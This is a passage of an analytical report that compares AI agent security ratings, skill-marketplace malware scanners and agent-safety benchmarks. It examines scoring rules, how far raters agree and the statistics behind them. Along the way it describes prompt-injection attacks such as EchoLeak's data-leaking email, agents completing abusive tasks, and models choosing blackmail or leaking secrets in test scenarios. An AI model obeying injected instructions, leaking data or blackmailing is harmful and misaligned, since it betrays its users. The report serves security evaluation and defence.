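The rule is reasonable because a buyer can't rely on a defence that nobody outside the company has examined, and some of the undocumented defences will turn out to be weak or missing. Without the rule, developers could raise their scores with marketing claims. Adversa AI acknowledges that the rule penalises closed products and shifts the burden of proof to the developer. But a single total combines the strength of the defences with the quality of the evidence, and a buyer may want to know these separately. A D of 5 could mean five good defences that nobody has checked, or one excellent defence and one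 mediocre one that outsiders have confirmed.

Adversa's method page also gives two different limits for closed products. The scoring table allows 2 points for a defence the developer has documented, but a later passage limits closed-source agents with strong, unverifiable defences to 1. The lower limit may apply only to products without technical documentation, but this isn't stated. In the example above, the choice between the two limits would change the score from 7.4 to 5.1.

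The agent profiles suggest that the higher limit applies in practice. Adversa AI's *Microsoft Copilot Agent Security Risks* gives Microsoft's consumer assistant 2 points for isolation based on Microsoft's own architecture guide, even though the company hasn't disclosed which technology it uses to contain the agent.

Adversa also treats certificates inconsistently. It says it excludes them from the score because they assess the company rather than the agent, yet full marks in monitoring require a certificate such as SOC 2 or AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents.

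### Penalties for agents that researchers have studied

Public evidence can also count against an agent. An attack that researchers have described but not carried out raises the relevant attack surface factor by 0.5 points. An attack demonstrated in a laboratory adds 1 point, and a published vulnerability of moderate severity adds 1.5. A severe vulnerability, a real incident, or a demonstrated attack that needs no action from the user adds 2. Adversa adds these penalties only for evidence about the specific agent, so an agent nobody has studied gets no penalty.

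Closely studied agents can therefore look worse than neglected ones. A popular agent's developer may have fixed all of its many published flaws, while an obscure agent still has flaws that nobody has looked for. Under the published formula, the penalty for a flaw remains after the developer fixes it.

These penalties affect the composite score much less than the evidence rules for defences do. Suppose an agent scores 3 on all ten attack surface factors, which gives it an A of 6, and researchers then publish severe vulnerabilities affecting the three most heavily weighted factors. A rises to 7.64, which moves the agent from the "high" band for attack surface to "critical". If B is 6 and D is 4, the composite score falls by only 0.15. If D is 10, the score rises by 0.15, because the formula treats a large attack surface as an advantage for a well-defended agent.

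Penalties can matter more for an agent's quadrant. The boundary between a low and a high attack surface is 5, and the boundary between weak and strong defences is 7. Microsoft's consumer Copilot scores 5.06 for attack surface and 7 for defence, which places it in "Fortified Leaders", the quadrant for powerful, well-defended agents. Without its penalties, its weighted attack surface would be at most about 4.2, which the lethal trifecta rule would raise to 4.8, still below the boundary. The penalties for published vulnerabilities therefore moved Copilot into the quadrant that Adversa calls "aspirational", but they did not change its composite score of 1.88, because its defence score is exactly 7.

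### Default settings and customers' settings

Adversa scores each agent on its default settings, as the developer documents them. If a developer offers a sandbox but leaves it switched off, Adversa mentions the sandbox in the agent's profile but gives no credit for it. The same applies to protections available only on more expensive plans. This rule is sensible for comparing products because a rater can't examine every customer's setup, and many customers never change the defaults.

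The score can still be far from right for a particular buyer, because customers choose their own settings and connections, and developers change the product after the rating. Neelou and colleagues report that the same platform's score can vary by a few points depending on its configuration, which can be more than the difference between whole classes of agents.

OpenClaw's default settings leave the sandbox off and let the agent run commands without asking first. A customer could turn on the sandbox, confine the agent's commands to one folder, make its files read-only and give it no credentials. Under Adversa's scoring rules, this would plausibly raise D from 1 to 3 and reduce B from 9.25 to about 5.6. The composite score would fall from 4.24 to about 3.6 if the attack surface stayed the same, and it would still fall if the attack surface dropped to the 4.8 minimum. The agent would be much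 safer but score worse, moving from medium to high risk under the published bands.

The composite score could discourage changes that would protect buyers, so those who calculate a second score for their own setup, as Neelou and colleagues recommend, should look at A, B and D separately.

It also isn't always clear which configuration a profile covers. The Copilot profile scores the consumer version, whose limited powers give it a low blast radius. But Adversa counts Copilot as having access to sensitive data because the enterprise version can read an organisation's emails and files. The profile also penalises Copilot for EchoLeak, an attack in which a malicious email made Microsoft 365 Copilot leak internal data without any action from the user. Microsoft 365 Copilot is the version for organisations and has its own AIRQ profile, so part of the consumer version's attack surface score is based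 on a different product.

Adversa makes one exception to the default principle. If a customer can turn off approval of the agent's actions in a single step, the agent gets at most 1 point for action controls, however good its approval system is by default. The exception is reasonable because some customers choose convenience over safety, but it also penalises those who leave the approval step on.

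### What the rating found

Neelou and colleagues placed the 100 agents in four quadrants.

| Quadrant | Attack surface | Defences | Share of agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fortified Leaders | 5 or more | 7 or more | 11% |
| Tight Operators | Below 5 | 7 or more | 33% |
| Humble Providers | Below 5 | Below 7 | 16% |
| Exposed Giants | 5 or more | Below 7 | 40% |

The most widely reported figure was the 11%, which Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* (2026) treated as a pass rate. But 44% of the agents reached the defence threshold, and Neelou and colleagues describe Tight Operators, not Fortified Leaders, as the lowest-risk group.

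The 11% figure also depends heavily on where Adversa drew the line for attack surface, which is at 5. About 98% of the agents have the lethal trifecta, so their attack surface score must be at least 4.8. All six Tight Operators among the 20 agents discussed above score exactly 4.8. If the line were at 4.8, at least 42% of all the agents would be Fortified Leaders. Neelou and colleagues acknowledge that the rule keeps several well-controlled infrastructure tools out of that quadrant on a technicality.

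Some differences between classes of agent are probably more reliable than these percentages. Coding agents and computer agents, which can control a whole computer, had the largest attack surfaces and blast radiuses and the weakest defences. Assistants built into office software and agents that run business processes were among the best defended, partly because they inherited access controls and audit systems from older products. Browser agents were spread across all four quadrants, so a buyer learns little about a product's risk from its being a browser agent. Adversa cautions that a different selection of agents could change the order of the classes.

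Help Net Security also reports Neelou's explanation that the worst-defended agents tend to enter companies without the checks a purchasing department would make. Employees often install coding agents themselves, for example.

The raters awarded 83% of the defence points without public evidence, which is the most important finding for the reliability of the ratings. The press release describes this as 83% of developers' security claims being impossible to verify independently, but the figure is a share of points awarded, not of claims made. A claim too poorly supported to earn any points wouldn't count, so the share of claims that outsiders can't verify could be higher.

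The press release says 98% of agents are "critically vulnerable out of the box", but that figure is the share with the lethal trifecta. Adversa checks only whether an agent has the three abilities, not whether its defences limit their use. Neelou and colleagues also report that tool execution explains 76% of the variation in blast radius. Some of that link is built into the method, because both scores depend on whether an agent can run code and reach files and credentials.

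Adversa rated only agents with enough public evidence to score most of the attack surface factors, so the results describe fairly well-documented agents. It also excluded pure chatbots, discontinued products and agents that few people use. Defences may be even harder to verify in the rest of the market, and a buyer considering an obscure product may find no rating.

Adversa has not published a test of whether low-scoring agents suffer more attacks. It says the weights reflect current threat data and an editorial judgement about which factors matter most. SecurityScorecard, by contrast, bases its weights on past company breaches. Neelou and colleagues themselves report that most confirmed incidents have involved add-ons, software packages and underlying platforms, while researchers have demonstrated complex prompt injection attacks mostly in laboratories. Yet configuration, the factor that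 deals most directly with add-ons and their suppliers, has a weight of only 8%. Comparing scores with later incidents would at least show whether the weights need changing, though past incidents may be a poor guide to future attacks on such new products.

### Scores produced by AI

AI systems do most of the rating. Adversa AI describes an automated process that collects evidence about an agent, writes a profile and calculates the scores. Two AI reviewers then check each score against the evidence, one as a system architect and the other as an analyst. People examine the results that the process flags and approve the final list.

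Adversa says that repeating the process with the same evidence gives "extremely close" scores, but not always identical ones. It also says two raters may score the same agent differently, and describes the variation as "bounded but real". It gives no figure for either kind of variation, so a buyer can't tell whether a half-point difference between two agents reflects a real difference in risk or only variation in scoring. Adversa could easily measure the variation between runs by repeating the process several times on the same evidence and publishing the spread of scores. To measure the variation between raters, it could ask several outside experts to score the same sample of agents.

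The profiles of Microsoft Copilot's consumer and enterprise versions suggest that the variation can matter. For monitoring, the scoring rules give 1 point for basic logging. The consumer version gets 1, though it offers users a conversation history but no structured audit log. The enterprise version gets 0, though Adversa AI's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Agent Security Risks* says that it records interactions in an audit log. For output filtering, the consumer version gets 1 and the enterprise version gets 0, although both profiles cite EchoLeak as a successful attack on that defence.

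If Microsoft 365 Copilot had received the same points for monitoring and output filtering as the consumer version, its D would have been 7 instead of 5, its composite score would have been 5.38 instead of 4.56, and it would have moved from Exposed Giants to Fortified Leaders. The lower score for output filtering may be justified, but the lower score for monitoring is hard to reconcile with the published rules.

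Many agents are close enough to a boundary for such judgements to matter. Eight of the 20 agents have a defence score of 6 or 7, so a one-point change could move them to another quadrant. Adversa has a written review for borderline cases, but it covers only defence scores within 0.3 of 7. Because defence scores are whole numbers, a score of 6 never triggers a review. The review also doesn't change the agent's score.

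AIRQ's scores could also show a halo effect like the one Berg and colleagues found among ESG raters, because the same automated process assigns all 21 of an agent's factor scores. Outsiders could look for it in the published factor scores, but they would need a second rater's scores to tell it apart from real differences between products.

### Company size and second opinions

Large developers can publish more security documentation than small ones, so Adversa's evidence rules could create a size bias like the one in ESG scores. The 20 agents' scores are only weak evidence for this. Eight of the agents come from six large developers: Microsoft (including GitHub), Salesforce, ServiceNow, Snowflake, Databricks and Anthropic. Their average score is 4.2, compared with 3.5 for the other 12. The gap could easily be chance in such a small sample, and Microsoft's consumer Copilot has the second-lowest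 score of the 20.

The averages for the separate scores are more suggestive. The two groups have almost the same average blast radius, 4.4 for the large developers and 4.5 for the others, but the large developers average 6.6 for defence and the others 5.1. The gap in defence scores fits a bias towards companies that publish more, but it also fits Neelou and colleagues' explanation that agents from established business platforms inherit real protections.

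Different raters' scores for the same agent are hard to compare. AI CERTs' *OpenClaw’s Two-Point Security Score Sparks Industry Alarm* reports that the researcher Lucas Valbuena ran automated attacks on OpenClaw with a platform called ZeroLeaks and gave it 2 points out of 100. Adversa gave OpenClaw 1 point out of 15 for defence, so the two raters broadly agree that it resists attack very poorly. But OpenClaw's composite AIRQ score is the seventh highest of the 20 agents, and a buyer who compared only the two headline scores would see a disagreement.

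hCaptcha, which sells protection against bots, tested five browser agents by asking them to carry out abusive tasks, such as resetting someone else's password. Perplexity's Comet completed 15 of 18 tasks, and two of the other agents completed all 18. Adversa also rates Comet and gives it four points out of 15 for defence, according to Adversa AI's *Perplexity Comet Agent Security Risks*. hCaptcha measured whether an agent refuses a harmful request from its own user, while Adversa mainly assesses whether an outsider can turn the agent against its user. An agent could do well on one and badly on the other, so a difference between these two ratings would reflect scope divergence and wouldn't show that either rater had made a mistake.

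## Security scanners that judge the same agent skills

Raters of whole agents seldom score the same agent for the same thing, so it is hard to tell how much they really disagree. Agent skills provide better evidence because marketplaces run several automated scanners over the same skills. Each scanner either flags a skill as possibly dangerous or doesn't, so researchers can count how often the scanners agree. On ClawHub, the public marketplace for OpenClaw skills, most flagged skills have a flag from only one of three scanners.

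### Three scanners and 67,453 skills

Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *ClawHub Security Signals*, compared the scanners' results for 67,453 skills listed on ClawHub on 31 May 2026.

- VirusTotal combines the results of about 70 antivirus engines and services that track the reputation of web addresses.
- A static scanner searches a skill's text and code for risky patterns, such as a password left in a file, without running anything.
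- SkillSpector, from the chip maker NVIDIA, uses rules and a language model to assess what a skill's instructions would let an agent do.

| Scanner | Skills flagged | Share of all skills |
|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 5,225 | 7.75% |
| Static scanner | 4,434 | 6.57% |
| SkillSpector | 32,856 | 48.71% |

At least one scanner flagged just over half of the skills (35,600) as suspicious or malicious. Of these, 81.9% had a flag from only one scanner. All three scanners flagged just 468 skills, or 0.69% of all the skills. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, ranged from 0.045 to 0.082 for the three pairs of scanners.

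Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, found much the same in ClawHub data from June. Of the 61,990 skills that all three scanners had covered, at least one scanner flagged 24,148, and all three flagged only 446.

### Why kappa could not have been high

VirusTotal and SkillSpector had the lowest kappa. Their results fit in a small table, worked out from the published counts.

| | SkillSpector flags | SkillSpector doesn't flag | Total |
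|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal flags | 3,286 | 1,939 | 5,225 |
| VirusTotal doesn't flag | 29,570 | 32,658 | 62,228 |
| Total | 32,856 | 34,597 | 67,453 |

Of the 34,795 skills that at least one scanner flagged, both flagged 3,286, so the Jaccard overlap is 3,286 / 34,795, or 0.094. The two scanners agreed on 35,944 skills, 53.3% of the total. If each had flagged the same number of skills at random, they would be expected to agree on 51.1%, so kappa is (0.533 − 0.511) / (1 − 0.511), or 0.045.

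Given how many skills each scanner flagged, agreement would have been highest if SkillSpector had flagged every skill that VirusTotal flagged. Even then, the scanners would have agreed on 59.0% of the skills, and kappa would have been only about 0.16. SkillSpector flagged 27,631 more skills than VirusTotal, so the two had to disagree on at least that many. They actually disagreed on 31,509, so the difference in totals accounts for 88% of the disagreement.

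The same calculation gives a very different result for VirusTotal and the static scanner, which flagged similar numbers of skills.

| Pair | Kappa | Highest possible kappa | Skills they disagreed on | Share accounted for by different totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal and SkillSpector | 0.045 | 0.16 | 31,509 | 88% |
| Static scanner and SkillSpector | 0.082 | 0.14 | 30,268 | 94% |
| VirusTotal and static scanner | 0.054 | 0.91 | 8,487 | 9% |

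Scanners flag different numbers of skills partly because their thresholds differ, meaning how much evidence each needs before it flags a skill. A scanner with a lower threshold flags more skills than one with a higher threshold, even if both would rank the skills in the same order. But SkillSpector also looks for more kinds of risk than an antivirus engine does, which would raise its total at any threshold. The 88% and 94% are therefore upper limits on what the threshold can explain.

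Koc and colleagues published SkillSpector's numerical scores along with its flags, so anyone could raise the cut-off until SkillSpector flagged only 5,225 skills, then count how many of those VirusTotal had also flagged. If the overlap stayed small, the threshold would not be the main reason the scanners disagree.

The threshold can't explain much of the disagreement between VirusTotal and the static scanner. They flagged only 586 of the same skills, compared with about 343 expected if each had chosen its flagged skills at random.

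### Different scanners look for different dangers

ClawHub gives each skill a final verdict of clean, suspicious or malicious, based on the scanner results and the skill's origin and moderation history. How a scanner's flags relate to these verdicts varies greatly between scanners.

| Final verdict | Skills | VirusTotal flags | Static scanner flags | SkillSpector flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 41,743 | 4.4% | 3.2% | 32.7% |
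| Suspicious | 25,504 | 12.7% | 12.0% | 75.3% |
| Malicious | 206 | 72.8% | 12.6% | 6.8% |

Koc and colleagues attribute the pattern to differences in what each scanner inspects, which is called scope divergence in ESG ratings. VirusTotal looks for known malware in a skill's files. SkillSpector looks for instructions that give an agent a lot of power or don't fully disclose what the skill does. For example, one skill uses the login from a user's desktop app to copy their meeting notes to local files. SkillSpector gave it a score of 100, and ClawHub called it clean. Both results make sense, because the skill does what it promises and contains nothing for an antivirus engine to find, but it would be dangerous in the wrong hands.

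Scope doesn't fully explain the bottom row. If malicious skills were outside what SkillSpector checks for, it should have flagged them about as often as clean ones, but it flagged them far less often. Missing results could be the reason, because SkillSpector had no usable result for 1,247 skills and the analysis counts those as not flagged. If many of the 206 malicious skills were among them, the 6.8% is a poor measure of how SkillSpector rates malicious skills.

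The verdicts are also weak evidence of which scanner was right. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 language model produced 99.6% of them and was given the scanner results first, so a scanner may match the verdict because it influenced the verdict. All six researchers work for the OpenClaw Foundation or NVIDIA, and their conclusion that a marketplace needs several layers of scanning suits organisations that built and run such a system. But the overlap counts don't depend on the verdicts, and Xiong and Zhang of Monash University also found little overlap.

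Xiong and Zhang asked two people with experience in software security to judge 180 skills without seeing the scanner results. They judged whether each skill raised a definite concern that a person should review, which is broader than whether it was malicious. After weighting the sample, Xiong and Zhang estimated that a scanner based on a language model had flagged 61% of the skills that needed review, VirusTotal 25% and a static scanner 22%. Adding more scanners helps, but about 24% of the skills that none of the three had flagged still needed review. The estimates apply to a pool of 276 skills whose exact files the researchers could verify, and may not hold for the rest of ClawHub.

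### Three marketplaces and the surrounding repository

Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) collected 238,180 skills from three marketplaces and GitHub for their paper *Context Matters*. The marketplaces' own scanners had flagged 46.8% of skills on ClawHub, 23% on Skills.sh and 6% on SkillsDirectory. A user could easily conclude from these rates that ClawHub was twice as dangerous as Skills.sh.

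The researchers also ran the same two tools on both marketplaces, and the gap narrowed. An open-source scanner from Cisco flagged 16.7% of skills on ClawHub and 14.0% on Skills.sh. A second tool, which the team built on OpenAI's GPT-5.3, flagged 38.8% and 27.3%. ClawHub may well have somewhat riskier skills, but much of the difference between 46.8% and 23% probably comes from the marketplaces' choice of scanners.

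Holzbauer and colleagues compared five scanners on 27,111 skills from Skills.sh. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 of the skills. Exactly one scanner flagged 6,032 of those, and all five flagged only 33. The GPT-based tool flagged 33% of the skills that Cisco's scanner flagged, but Cisco's scanner flagged only 10% of those that the GPT-based tool flagged. Both percentages describe the same shared skills, but they differ because the GPT-based tool flagged about three times as many skills in total.

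VirusTotal's results also differ between dates. It flagged 36.2% of the ClawHub skills it scanned in this study, which dates from around March 2026, but only 7.75% in the snapshot from the end of May. ClawHub more than tripled in size in between, and the two teams may have treated VirusTotal's results differently. Neither study explains the drop.

Holzbauer and colleagues then tested whether flagged skills still looked suspicious in context. Many skills belong to a larger software project, and a command that looks alarming by itself may be ordinary there. They started with 8,153 cases that both Cisco's scanner and the GPT-based tool had rated as high risk, leaving out ClawHub because its skills have no surrounding GitHub project. They drew 3,000 at random and downloaded the project for 2,887. A language model compared each skill with parts of the project's documentation and code.

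Only 15 of the 2,887 cases (0.52%) still looked suspicious, which is good evidence that scanners raise many false alarms when they assess a skill in isolation. The check costs about one US cent per skill.

The study does not show that 99.5% of the flags were false. It counted a case as suspicious only if the skill matched its project and the project itself looked suspicious, so a harmful skill in an ordinary-looking project would not count. Counting every case that scored below 40 on the team's scale for how well the project supported the skill would give 121, eight times as many. Two reviewers inspected the 18 projects still available from a sample of 20, and both considered all 18 benign. That is reassuring, but finding no bad cases in a sample of 18 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 15%.

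### How accurate the scanners are on labelled skills

Researchers measure how often scanners are right by testing them on skills already known or believed to be malicious or benign. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, November 2026) reports results for 80 malicious and 60 benign skills.

| Scanner | Malicious skills detected | False alarms on benign skills |
|---|---|---|
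| Microsoft's OSS-Detect-Backdoor | 26 of 80 (33%) | 17 of 60 (28%) |
| YARA with public rules | 73 of 80 (91%) | 49 of 60 (82%) |
| Cisco's scanner | 73 of 80 (91%) | 33 of 60 (55%) |
| Cisco's scanner with a language model | 68 of 80 (85%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |
| The team's own system | 68 of 80 (85%) | 5 of 60 (8%) |

A detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate. YARA, which searches files for patterns described in a set of rules, caught 91% of the malicious skills but flagged 87% of all the skills in the test. The team had used a separate set of 560 skills to choose its threshold of 11 alerts. On that set, a random malicious skill ranked above a random benign one in number of alerts only about 47% of the time. This is no better than chance, so no threshold could have made YARA's alert count useful. Cisco's scanner scored 72% on the same measure, and a better threshold might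 help it. However, neither YARA nor the Microsoft tool was designed specifically for agent skills.

False alarms matter even more in a real marketplace, where malicious skills are a small minority. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 skills are malicious. At the rates in the table, Cisco's scanner without a language model would catch 91 of them and wrongly flag 5,445 other skills, so fewer than two in every 100 flags would be correct. The team's own system would catch 85 and wrongly flag 825, so about nine in every 100 would be correct.

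That system runs each skill in a sandbox, then gives a language model both the record of what happened and the results of a static scan. Given only the skill's contents, the system detected 68% of the malicious skills and wrongly flagged 35% of the benign ones. Adding the sandbox record helped most, raising detection to 79% and cutting false alarms to 8%. Adding the static results as well raised detection to 85%.

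But Truong-Le and colleagues were testing their own system, and they gave it a much larger language model than they gave Cisco's scanner. They also ran each skill in the sandbox only once, so they don't know how much the results would vary. They took 200 of the 300 benign skills in their whole collection from a curated public list without checking them independently, so a few of the false alarms may have been correct.

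### One scanner that detected 2.5%, 36% or 91%

At least three such tests in 2026 included Cisco's scanner. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) used 3,944 malicious and 4,000 benign skills. *MaliciousSkillBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combined skills from 13 public sources and tested scanners on 839 malicious and 545 benign ones. Cisco's scanner ran without a language model in all three tests.

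| Test of Cisco's scanner | What counted as a flag | Malicious skills detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Only high or critical alerts | 2.5% | 1.1% |
| Guo and colleagues | The scanner's supplied rules | 35.6% | 9.6% |
| Truong-Le and colleagues | Any alert | 91% | 55% |

Detection and false alarms rise together, as they would if someone gradually lowered a single scanner's threshold. The threshold probably explains much of this pattern, although the tests used different skills, and Wang and colleagues gave the scanner only each skill's main file. A buyer who saw just one of these tests could conclude that the scanner was useless, cautious or far too sensitive.

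Settings had an even larger effect on SkillSpector. It flagged almost half of the skills on ClawHub, but it detected none of the malicious skills when Wang and colleagues switched off its language model and counted only its recommendations to block a skill.

The choice of test skills can also reverse a ranking. In the test by Guo and colleagues, VirusTotal detected only 21.6% of the malicious skills, most of which the team had generated to cover many kinds of attack. It detected 87.9% of the 703 skills that real attackers had published, which put it near the top. Two accounts had published 81% of those skills, and most of them delivered malware, which is what VirusTotal is built to find. It caught 99% of the skills that delivered malware but only 9% of those that stole passwords and other credentials.

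VirusTotal also raised just four false alarms on the 4,000 benign skills. That figure overstates its accuracy, because the team chose popular skills that had already passed ClawHub's screening, which includes VirusTotal.

For scanners that use a language model, the choice of model matters too. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) reports results from SkillTrustBench, a test whose developers ran Tencent's scanner AI-Infra-Guard with various models. The best models scored above 0.98 on a "loose" version of F1, which combines detection with the share of flags that are correct. The false-alarm rate varied most between models. Tencent's own security lab helped to create the test. The same scanner scored lower, at 0.856 on F1, when Guo and colleagues tested it with GPT-5.4-mini on different skills.

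Even one scanner using one model may give different answers about the same skill. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) cites a report to NVIDIA that SkillSpector has no controls on the randomness of its language model, so other people can't reproduce its published recommendations.

### Scope, measurement and threshold

Berg and colleagues rescaled the ESG scores, which removed differences in strictness. Researchers can't rescale a yes-or-no flag, so differences in strictness remain part of the disagreement between scanners.

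No study has measured exactly how much each cause contributes to scanner disagreement, but the ClawHub figures give a rough idea. In pairs that include SkillSpector, about nine-tenths of the disagreement comes from the scanners flagging different numbers of skills, which depends on both threshold and scope. Between VirusTotal and the static scanner, scope is probably the main cause. VirusTotal recognises known malware, while the static scanner looks for risky code and exposed passwords, and a skill can easily have one problem without the other.

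Measurement divergence certainly exists, since changing the language model inside a scanner changes its results. But it is harder to find in these data because the scanners don't report on a common list of dangers, and without one nobody can separate measurement from scope. So far, scope and threshold look more important than measurement for skill scanners, unlike in Berg and colleagues' main analysis of ESG ratings.

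### Why a verdict on a skill differs from a rating of an agent

Some of this disagreement should matter less for ratings of whole agents. A scanner has to decide whether a stranger's skill is an attack. A commercial agent usually comes from a known company that isn't trying to harm its customers, so a rater can concentrate on how exposed the agent is and how much damage an attacker could do. Both are matters of degree, so the rater can publish a score for each and let buyers set their own thresholds. Thresholds become a problem again if the rater publishes only a pass or fail, or if readers read a category that way, as happened with AIRQ's Fortified Leaders.

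In other ways, an agent is harder to rate than a skill. A skill is a fixed set of files, so several scanners can examine the same files, but an agent's behaviour depends on its model, settings and permissions. Xiong and Zhang point out that the same skill can have different powers in different agents. Two skills that are harmless separately can also be risky together, for instance if one reads private files and the other sends messages.

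A rater therefore can't work out an agent's security by counting flags on its skills. Suppose an agent has 20 harmless skills and a scanner has a false-alarm rate of 5%. If the errors are independent, the scanner has a 64% chance of flagging at least one of them. Holzbauer and colleagues found this effect in software projects on Skills.sh, where 19% of the skills had been flagged by at least one scanner, but 46% of the projects contained a flagged skill. Among projects with widely installed skills, the figure was 61%. A rater who failed any agent with a flagged skill would mostly penalise agents for having many skills.

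## Safety benchmarks that rank the same models

A scanner assesses a skill from its files, but a rater can also test how a model behaves, usually with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. Every rater can run the same tasks without relying on what a developer has published. Even so, safety benchmarks often rank the same models very differently. Much of this disagreement arises because the benchmarks differ in scope, and those that test the same narrow behaviour can agree well.

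### Three benchmarks and 18 models

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a developer choosing a model can use one agent-safety score in place of another. It compares how three benchmarks ranked the same 18 models.

| Benchmark | The model's task | Safe behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| R-Judge | Read records of what agents did and label each record safe or unsafe | Labelling the records correctly |
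| InjecAgent | Respond to tool output that contains hidden instructions | Not following the instructions |
| AgentHarm | Carry out a harmful task that the user has asked for | Completing as little of the task as possible |

Based on the published scores, the correlation between the rankings was about 0.39 for R-Judge and InjecAgent, 0.02 for R-Judge and AgentHarm, and −0.22 for InjecAgent and AgentHarm. The R-Judge ranking here uses the share of safe records that a model recognised as safe. Wang and colleagues reported a median correlation of 0.22, but that figure appears to ignore the minus sign. With the sign included, the median is about 0.02.

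Some models did very well on one benchmark and badly on another.

| Model | R-Judge: safe records recognised | InjecAgent: attacks resisted | AgentHarm: safety score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4% | 32% | 89% |
| o3-mini | 97% | 87% | 77% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 79% | 94% | 42% |
| Mistral Large | 50% | 81% | 24% |

These results are compatible. InjecAgent tests attacks by outsiders and AgentHarm tests harmful requests from users, which is also how Adversa's and hCaptcha's ratings of Comet differ. A developer could train a model to refuse harmful requests without training it to ignore instructions in an email. R-Judge doesn't test the model's own actions. Wang and colleagues didn't expect the rankings to match, and they don't think the mismatch makes any of the benchmarks invalid. They object to using one of these scores as a general measure of safety.

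A model can also score well through incompetence, because AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, had the highest score of the 18, at 89%, which may partly reflect harmful tasks that it tried and failed to complete.

The same problem appears in *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that hides malicious instructions in the emails, web pages and bank records an agent reads. Cohere's Command R+ carried out the attacker's task in only 1% of cases, the lowest rate of ten models. But it completed only 25% of its users' ordinary tasks, again the lowest. GPT-4o completed 69% of the ordinary tasks and carried out the attacker's task in 48% of cases. A buyer needs both figures to tell a secure model from one that can't do much.

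The 18 models came out in 2024 and 2025, so their scores are more useful as evidence about the benchmarks than as a guide to current models.

### How scoring rules change the results

R-Judge's main score is F1, which combines recall (the share of unsafe records that the model labels unsafe) and precision (the share of its "unsafe" labels that are correct).

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

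R-Judge has 571 records, 301 of them unsafe. A program that labelled every record unsafe would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 301/571, or 0.527, which gives an F1 of 0.690. Five of the 21 models with usable R-Judge results scored lower, between 0.30 and 0.57, although Wang and colleagues found that all five could distinguish safe from unsafe records to some extent.

F1 can also give very different models similar scores. o3-mini correctly labelled 97% of the safe records and about 55% of the unsafe ones, for an F1 of 0.702. Llama 3.1 8B labelled nearly everything unsafe, and its F1 works out at about 0.70. Balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of safe and unsafe records that a model labels correctly, separates the two. o3-mini scores 0.76 and Llama 3.1 8B scores 0.52, barely above the 0.5 a model would get by always answering "unsafe".

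The choice of score affects what R-Judge seems to measure. Models' F1 scores had a correlation of 0.76 with their results on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but the share of safe records they recognised had a correlation of only 0.16. If two raters cited R-Judge using these different scores, the one using F1 would be reporting something much closer to general ability.

InjecAgent has a missing-data problem like the one in sustainability ratings. Models sometimes produce output that its scoring program can't interpret. Llama 3.1 8B gave a valid answer in only 116 of 300 cases, and it resisted 32% of the attacks in those cases. Its score would be 74% if the invalid answers counted as safe and 12% if they counted as successful attacks. Counting them as safe would put it ahead of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which gave 297 valid answers and scored 71% under the same rule.

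### Patterns that faded as more models were added

Wang and colleagues initially found a correlation of −0.64 between R-Judge and AgentHarm scores across seven models, which suggested that models that were good at recognising safe behaviour were worse at refusing harmful tasks. When they had results for 18 models, the correlation was 0.02, or almost none.

To see how easily a small sample could mislead them, the researchers drew random groups of seven from the 18 models. A quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. The correlation across all 18 models was also unstable, since leaving out a single developer's models could move it as low as −0.22 or as high as 0.39.

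Another correlation also weakened with more models. Among 21 models, those with more general knowledge were more likely to choose blackmail or leak secrets in fictional scenarios, and the correlation between knowledge and safe behaviour was −0.44. Among 40 models, it was −0.16, although the margin of error is wide enough that the change could be due to chance. Early comparisons of agent ratings will probably cover few products, so a surprising correlation in one of them may also disappear when researchers add more.

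### Twelve newer models and a score that may be reversed

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 12 newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on AgentHarm, InjecAgent, AgentDojo and ODCV-Bench. ODCV-Bench tests whether an agent breaks ethical, legal or safety rules under pressure to meet a performance target. For the 11 models with complete results, Kendall's W, a measure of agreement among rankings, was 0.10, and the researchers concluded that the four rankings were essentially unrelated.

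That conclusion depends heavily on AgentDojo, whose scores Li and colleagues may have reversed. They calculated the rate of successful attacks as one minus AgentDojo's "security" score, which is correct if a high score means that the agent resisted the attacks. But Debenedetti and colleagues describe a security function that "checks whether the attacker goal has been met". A positive result would then mean that the attack had succeeded, and subtracting the score from one would give the rate of failed attacks.

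The settings Li and colleagues list match a later version of the benchmark, described in *AgentDojo* from Inspect Evals, a public collection of AI tests. Its documentation is ambiguous because it defines security as whether the agent avoided carrying out the attacker's goal, but then adds "targeted attack success rate" in brackets, which measures the opposite.

The results make a reversal look likely. Li and colleagues report that attacks on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded 100% of the time on AgentDojo and 0% of the time on InjecAgent, which also tests prompt injection. When Inspect Evals ran AgentDojo on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a much older model, attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time.

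There are also reasons to believe the printed figures. Li and colleagues argue that highly capable agents follow all instructions, including an attacker's, and Debenedetti and colleagues found in 2024 that more capable models tended to be easier to attack. The attacks are also worded differently in the two benchmarks, which can change the results substantially. Li and colleagues add that the models ranked similarly across AgentDojo's settings, but that would be equally true if every score were reversed, so it doesn't help show whether the printed figures are correct.

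Recalculating W from the published table shows how much is at stake.

| Kendall's W for 11 models | AgentDojo scores as printed | AgentDojo scores reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Before correcting for ties | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| After correcting for ties | 0.19 | 0.56 |

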